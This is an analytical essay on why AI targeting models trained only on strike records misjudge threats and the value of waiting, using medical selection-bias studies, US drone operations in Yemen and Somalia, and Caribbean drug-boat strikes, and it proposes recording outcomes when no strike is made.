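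This happens because some heart disease shows up clearly on an ECG and some does not. If a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors will usually order the invasive test only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Many of the tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore ill, and the model learns that a normal ECG is a bad sign, although for untested patients it is usually reassuring. The worst model had been trained only on unstable angina, a condition that often leaves the ECG normal. Among untested patients, 34.3 percent of those in its lowest-scoring tenth had a major event, compared with 5.7 percent in its highest-scoring tenth.

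Strikes could produce the same reversal. Imagine 1,000 ordinary houses, 20 of which hide rockets, and 100 walled compounds with military trucks outside, 60 of which do. The force strikes all the compounds but only the 10 houses that a reliable informant has named, and all 10 hide rockets. A model trained on those strikes, with data on the buildings but not the informant's tips, would estimate that 100 percent of ordinary houses and 60 percent of compounds hide rockets, although the true rate for the houses is 2 percent.

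Reweighting by appearance would count each of the 10 struck houses as 100 houses and still give 100 percent. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, a model ranked untested patients correctly 37.8 percent of the time, and reweighting on the model's inputs also left that figure unchanged. Including the hidden warning sign that had influenced the doctors raised it to 63.8 percent. But even simulated patients without the warning sign had at least a 5 percent chance of being tested. An ordinary house that no informant has named has almost no chance of being struck, so adding every informant's report to the database would still leave such houses without labels.

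Training the model only on the kind of disease that an ECG can show worked just as well for ranking in the simulation. In the real data, a model trained to find fully blocked arteries ranked untested patients correctly 70.9 percent of the time. The equivalent in targeting would be to train a model to predict whether a launcher is visible and have people judge the threat using other sources. Such a model would miss rockets hidden in houses, but it would not learn that ordinary houses are suspicious.

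### What a wide range can tell a commander

Defenders of these methods can reply that a wide range is useful because it shows when a recommendation depends on an assumption. Rambachan and colleagues advise researchers to report bounds and justify the assumptions behind them. For the 600 unstruck rocket stores, the ordinary model gives a 90 percent chance of a threat. A more candid report would give the full range the labels allow, zero to 100 percent, and note that striking breaks even only if unstruck sites are at least 83 percent as likely as struck ones to be real. An officer who knows that nobody could corroborate any of the 600 would probably reject that assumption immediately.

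The reply also applies to the 400 corroborated sites, where the uncertainty is about how many threats waiting would stop. The software could show the commander that, under the original scoring, its recommendation to strike assumes that waiting would stop fewer than two-thirds of them. He may have good reason to believe that, for instance if the crews are already loading their launchers, but he would know that the assumption rested on his own judgment rather than on the data.

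A range helps only if the commander sees it and has time to think about it, which is doubtful at the pace critics describe in Iran. A developer who wants a firmer recommendation can also choose a stronger assumption and get a range that misses the truth, as the range of 63 to 90 percent did. The methods that narrow the range for threats can't narrow it for waiting, because they all need at least some labeled cases and a strike record has none for waiting. However many strikes the force adds, waiting might still stop none of the threats or all of them.

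## The case for recording what happens when no strike is made

An armed force can find out how often waiting works only by leaving some targets alone and checking on them later. For targets it has already struck, it can ask experts to estimate what would have happened without the strike. Both methods take surveillance aircraft or skilled staff away from other work, and people can die because a force waited, so the case for a non-strike record depends on how much the force would learn.

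### What the record would contain

No armed force appears to have published a standard for such a record, but the gaps in strike records suggest what it would need.

| Entry | When staff make it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every nominated target, with the evidence for and against it | At nomination | Keeps rejected candidates in the data |
| The options considered, with the result expected from each | Before the decision | Shows whether capture or waiting was a real possibility |
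| The decision, the reason for it and what any software contributed | At the decision | Separates strikes called off for bad weather from strikes called off for weak evidence |
| What happened at the site or to the person | After 7, 30 and 90 days, whatever the decision | Gives every option the same test |
| How closely anyone was watching | At each follow-up | Distinguishes "no attack" from "nobody looked" |

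Staff would have to save the evidence as it stood when the decision was made. If they kept editing the file, they would add facts that analysts learned later, and a model tested on the file would seem to predict things that nobody could have known at the time.

The reason a force did not strike a site helps show whether that site is comparable to the ones it did strike. Suppose a force calls off 50 strikes because of cloud, and attacks later come from 20 of those sites. It calls off another 50 because the evidence has weakened, and attacks come from 5. The cloudy sites are a fair guide to the sites the force struck on clear days, so if it had waited, attacks would have come from about 40 percent of those. If a database labels all 100 sites only as "no strike", the estimate falls to 25 percent, which makes waiting look safer than it would have been.

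Strikes called off at the last minute are especially useful to follow up, because the target has already passed every check and an aircraft is often overhead. The daily cutoff in the U.S. Air Force's process could also help. Targets ranked just below the cutoff should be much like those just above it, so following up the lower-ranked ones would give a comparison like the one based on rounded scores in Vietnam, without holding back any strikes. The comparison would fail if staff moved favored targets above the cutoff, or if aircraft hit the leftover targets the next morning.

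### When the aircraft leaves

Tracking people who were not struck requires sensors that commanders usually want to use elsewhere. The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, based on documents leaked in 2015, describes a Pentagon task force's study of American operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Most objectives in Yemen were about 500 kilometers from the American base in Djibouti, and some in Somalia were more than 1,000 kilometers away, so aircraft could spend half their flying time in transit. Three continuous watches over Yemen required an average of 15 flights a day. Before a strike, commanders massed several aircraft over one target and surveillance of other targets stopped, so each strike could leave the force with less information about people it had not struck.

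Partial follow-up can also mislead. Suppose a force spares 100 sites, and attacks later come from 20 of them. It keeps watching only the 40 that look most dangerous, which include 16 of the 20. The attack rate among the watched sites is 40 percent, twice the true rate of 20 percent. If analysts count the 60 unwatched sites as quiet, they get 16 percent, which is too low. Without further assumptions, they can conclude only that the rate lies between 16 and 76 percent.

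Following a random sample would work better and take fewer aircraft. Suppose staff follow 60 of the 600 unstruck rocket stores in the earlier example, chosen at random, and find that 18 are real threats. The share among all 600 is then probably between 19 and 41 percent, whereas the strike record alone left open any share from zero to 100 percent. Even 41 percent is far below the 75 percent at which strikes break even under the original scoring. Sampling would also keep the work manageable. If Israel's targeting staff produced 100 targets a day and attacked half, as Aviv Kochavi described, following every unstruck site would add about 50 sites a day. But watching a site helps only if the surveillance eventually reveals what is inside, and a cellar full of rockets may look the same from the air for months.

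### What each action reveals

| Action | What the force can learn | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Whether the weapon hit, and sometimes what the target was | What the target would have done, and often documents, phones and witnesses |
| Capture | Who the person is, what he carried and whom he worked with | What he would have done if left alone |
| Waiting | Whether suspicious behavior has an innocent explanation, and whether an attack follows | Possibly the target, if he disappears |

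American special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan worked in a cycle they called find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze. In the last two steps, they used interrogations and seized material to find the next target. According to the Pentagon study, there was typically nobody on the ground after a killing in Yemen or Somalia to collect a laptop or question a suspect. Strikes made up 75 percent of operations in those two countries, and the study concluded that they significantly reduced the intelligence available from detainees and captured material.

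One capture might correct the labels of several people, because a prisoner's phone can confirm who he is and show that analysts misjudged some of his contacts. The forces had poor substitutes for this evidence. Intercepted signals supplied more than half of the intelligence on targets, but the military received only about 50 reports of cellphone data a month from Yemen and 160 from Somalia, compared with 8,900 from Afghanistan.

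The Intercept notes that the military was eager at the time to argue for more bases and drones, which is a reason to be cautious about the study's complaints of too few aircraft. The study's finding about killing less obviously supports that argument. General Joseph Votel, then head of U.S. Special Operations Command, said much the same as that finding in 2015.

The study recommended more captures by local partner forces. But security forces in Yemen and Somalia were unreliable, and some had links to torture, which can produce false confessions and therefore false labels. Raids by American troops avoid some of these problems but put soldiers at risk. According to *On the Limitations of Air-Power for Counter-Insurgency/ Counter-Terror Operations* (2015), the 27 raids in Operation Haymaker caused no American casualties, though commanders may have avoided raids where they expected resistance.

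### Boats boarded and boats destroyed

The US Coast Guard stops and searches suspected drug boats. Since September 2025, the US military has also been destroying them. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that the strikes had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people by December 1, 2026.

The Coast Guard's searches show how often its suspicions are wrong. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, reproduces a letter in which the service reported 212 boardings between September 2024 and early October 2025. The Coast Guard found no contraband on 41 boats, or 19 percent, and 24 of those 41 cases appeared to involve no federal crime. It used no lethal force in any of these boardings, although it used other force to warn or disable boats 105 times. Only 14 boardings took place near Venezuela, and 3 of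 those boats had no contraband. With so few cases, the true share of boats without contraband there could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 51 percent.

If the 81 destroyed vessels were like the boats the Coast Guard boarded, about 16 of them carried no drugs. But the military may have had better intelligence about the boats it struck. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins told Putterman (2025, *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches*) that people may demand much more certainty before shooting at a boat than before boarding one. He also pointed out that crews can throw drugs overboard, so a boat found without drugs may have been carrying them earlier.

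The strikes do little to settle the question because they tend to destroy the cargo and kill the crew. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that after a strike killed six people on November 30, 2026, Southern Command said "confirmed intelligence" had shown the boat was trafficking drugs but did not identify the dead. The Pentagon's count of 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025 excludes everyone who died on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

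The military could test the accuracy of its intelligence by having the Coast Guard board a random sample of boats that meet the standard for a strike. If the Coast Guard boarded 30 boats and found drugs on all of them, the true share of boats without drugs would probably be below 10 percent. If it found no drugs on 6 of the 30, the standard for killing a crew would look no more accurate than the one for searching a boat.

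Such a test seems practical. A writer in The Cipher Brief describes how Coast Guard marksmen in helicopters shoot out speedboats' engines so that the Coast Guard can arrest the crews and seize the drugs. He believes American ships in the Caribbean could have seized the first five boats the military destroyed. Videos showed that four of the boats had already stopped moving.

### Experiments in holding fire

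An armed force can't lawfully carry out the exploratory strikes that apple tasting would require. But the law of war permits attacks on military targets without generally requiring them, so a force can experiment with holding fire at places it could lawfully strike.

The law already requires some waiting in doubtful cases. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. In his reading, a precaution is feasible if the harm it spares civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay or a missed target. An attacker can't weigh the two without knowing how often the system is wrong. If two in ten of the people it flags are civilians, a delay that halves the error spares one in ten. If one in a hundred is a civilian, the same delay spares only one in two hundred and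 is harder to justify. Wolf's list of possible precautions in choosing which features such a system uses begins with establishing the error rate. A strike record can't provide that rate for people the force flagged but did not strike.

The main objection to experiments is that waiting can get people killed. Suppose the force in the earlier example waits at 100 of its 400 corroborated rocket stores, chosen at random. About 90 are real threats. If waiting stops 60 percent of them, the other 36 attacks go ahead, while the force spares 10 harmless sites. The force would then estimate that waiting works 60 percent of the time, give or take 10 percentage points. That range includes the break-even rate of two-thirds, so even after 36 attacks the experiment would not settle whether to wait.

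Waiting is easier to justify at the uncorroborated sites. Of 100 such sites, about 30 are real threats and 70 are harmless, so under the original scoring the force should hold fire there anyway. Recording what happens next would show how often the real threats at these sites never lead to an attack. But crews at well-corroborated sites may behave differently, perhaps because they are better organized, and those are the sites where the choice between striking and waiting is close.

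Commanders can make waiting safer by deciding in advance what would end it, such as a crew loading a launcher. If a crew does so on the ninth day and the force strikes, staff should record the strike as one result of waiting. If they instead counted the case as a decision to strike, the data on waiting would lose its most dangerous cases and waiting would look safer than it is.

Medical researchers assign treatments at random when experts honestly disagree about which is better, and normally only to patients who consent. Families near a rocket site have not consented to an experiment that could endanger them, whether through the rockets or the bomb. A force should therefore start by studying the delays that weather, fuel and the daily cutoff already cause. It can learn a good deal from these without anyone deliberately adding to the risk.

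### Expert estimates after cardiac arrest

Once the force has struck, no follow-up can show what would have happened if it had waited. The closest medical parallel is Shen and colleagues' study of cardiac-arrest patients. Of the 1,429 patients for whom experts had to estimate the missing outcome, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

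The experts' judgments came from an earlier study by Elmer and colleagues. Each expert read an anonymous case summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. The experts chose among seven answers, from no chance to more than 50 percent, and most answers were 1 percent or less.

Shen and colleagues converted the answers to probabilities and averaged them for each patient. They then trained a neural network to minimize

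error on known outcomes + λ × average squared gap from the experts' estimates

When λ is zero, the network learns only from the 1,068 patients whose outcomes doctors observed. A higher λ moves its predictions for the other patients closer to the experts' estimates. The researchers also varied how much weight the network gave to patients known not to have recovered.

| Use of expert estimates | How often the model ranks a recovered patient above an unrecovered one | Average squared error on known outcomes | Average gap from the experts |
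|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate | 88.3% | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong | 88.4% | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

As the network's estimates moved closer to the experts', its probabilities for patients with known outcomes became much less accurate, although it ranked those patients about as well as before. About 68 percent of them recovered, so giving each one a 68 percent chance would produce an error of 0.218, lower than that of either version that used the experts' estimates. Part of the increase in error came from the method, since a different kind of model, trained on the averages of the experts' estimates as if they were outcomes, got within 16 points of the experts with an error of 0.173.

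The experts may still have been closer to the truth about the unknown patients than the network that ignored them. Two-thirds of the unknown patients were in the deepest category of coma, compared with 9 percent of those known to have recovered. A model that learns mostly from people who recovered could easily overestimate the chances of the rest. Shen and colleagues argue that developers should choose openly between accuracy on known cases and agreement with experts on unknown ones.

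In a similar review of strikes, experts from outside the unit would read each file as it stood before the strike, without being told the decision or the result. They would estimate the chance of an attack within 30 days if the force had waited, and the chance that a raid would have succeeded. The review could show how strong the experts found the case for a strike, where they disagreed and how far the software's estimates were from theirs. It could not establish what would have happened, and a faulty file, like the Minab entry, could mislead every reviewer.

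Doctors also have an advantage over officers because they have seen many comatose patients whose treatment continued. An officer may rarely hear what became of a target that the force left alone. The review could partly make up for this by including files on targets where the force waited. If reviewers gave 100 of those targets a 30 percent chance each of producing an attack, and only 10 did, analysts would have reason to lower the reviewers' estimates for similar targets that the force had struck. This check requires a non-strike record, so expert opinion can't fully replace one.

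### The American plan for civilian-harm data

The United States came close to building one part of such a record. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan with 133 steps to reduce and respond to civilian harm, due by September 2025. According to Just Security, the plan put staff at the military's regional and other major commands to assess harm and analyze where civilians were. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives, and that a shared data platform was on track to open that October.

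The Pentagon then withdrew much of its support. Senior officials proposed major changes in February 2025, and parts of the department stopped funding the platform and lost or reassigned staff, although the defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline, partly because of the cuts and partly because hiring problems and weak oversight had already delayed the work. According to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new secondary name), the center shrank from about 40 people to 9 during 2025. Work on a central store of civilian-harm information stalled, and the center began looking for a temporary substitute.

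*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports, citing officials, that the remaining staff can't investigate major incidents such as the Minab bombing. In May 2026 the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

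The center did make progress on tools for planners. It developed a map layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System. It also tested an AI assistant that, in one exercise, cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent. That figure doesn't show whether the staff's conclusions were right.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian protection program over the unanimous objections of top commanders, according to Megan Rose in NHPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In August 2026 a partial restoration seemed possible. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a month later, an international group on protecting civilians that the United States had helped found met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation. The Pentagon's policy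 chief told the inspector general that reviews of the center and related policy were under way, but disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law.

Even a finished platform would have filled only part of the gap. It was meant for information on civilian harm, so it would probably have held little about a rocket crew that went home or a suspect soldiers arrested. Public accounts of the action plan don't describe any regular review of strikes commanders called off.

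### Identifying objects without recommending strikes

Until there is a record of what happens when no strike is made, a cautious rule would let software identify objects, which it can learn to do from labeled pictures, but not recommend strikes.

Brian Hudson, a political analyst, makes a narrower proposal in Foreign Policy In Focus. He wants Congress to require a temporary suspension of an AI targeting system in comparable missions whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, followed by an independent review of the system's data and a public explanation. This would respond to a disaster like Minab, but not to strikes on real fighters whom the force could have captured or to deaths that nobody reported.

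One objection to the cautious rule is that human planners don't know what waiting would achieve either, so banning software recommendations would leave them just as uncertain. Planners might also treat an identification as advice to strike, as participants did in the terrorist-identification experiment. But the rule would still stop software from presenting a guess about waiting as a calculated result.

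How well a rule against recommending strikes would work depends on what the software identifies. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from features that only tend to go with membership, such as changing phones often. If a model detects a rocket launcher in a field, an analyst can check the picture. But if it labels a man a probable militant because of his phone habits, that label is already the most disputed judgment, and the rule would not prevent it. For people, the rule would also have to cover identification by indirect signs.

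A less drastic rule would let software rank strikes only if it displayed waiting and capture beside them, with their values marked as unknown. The commander would have to enter his own estimates of those values before approving a strike. When he decided to wait, staff could compare his estimate with what they found 30 days later.
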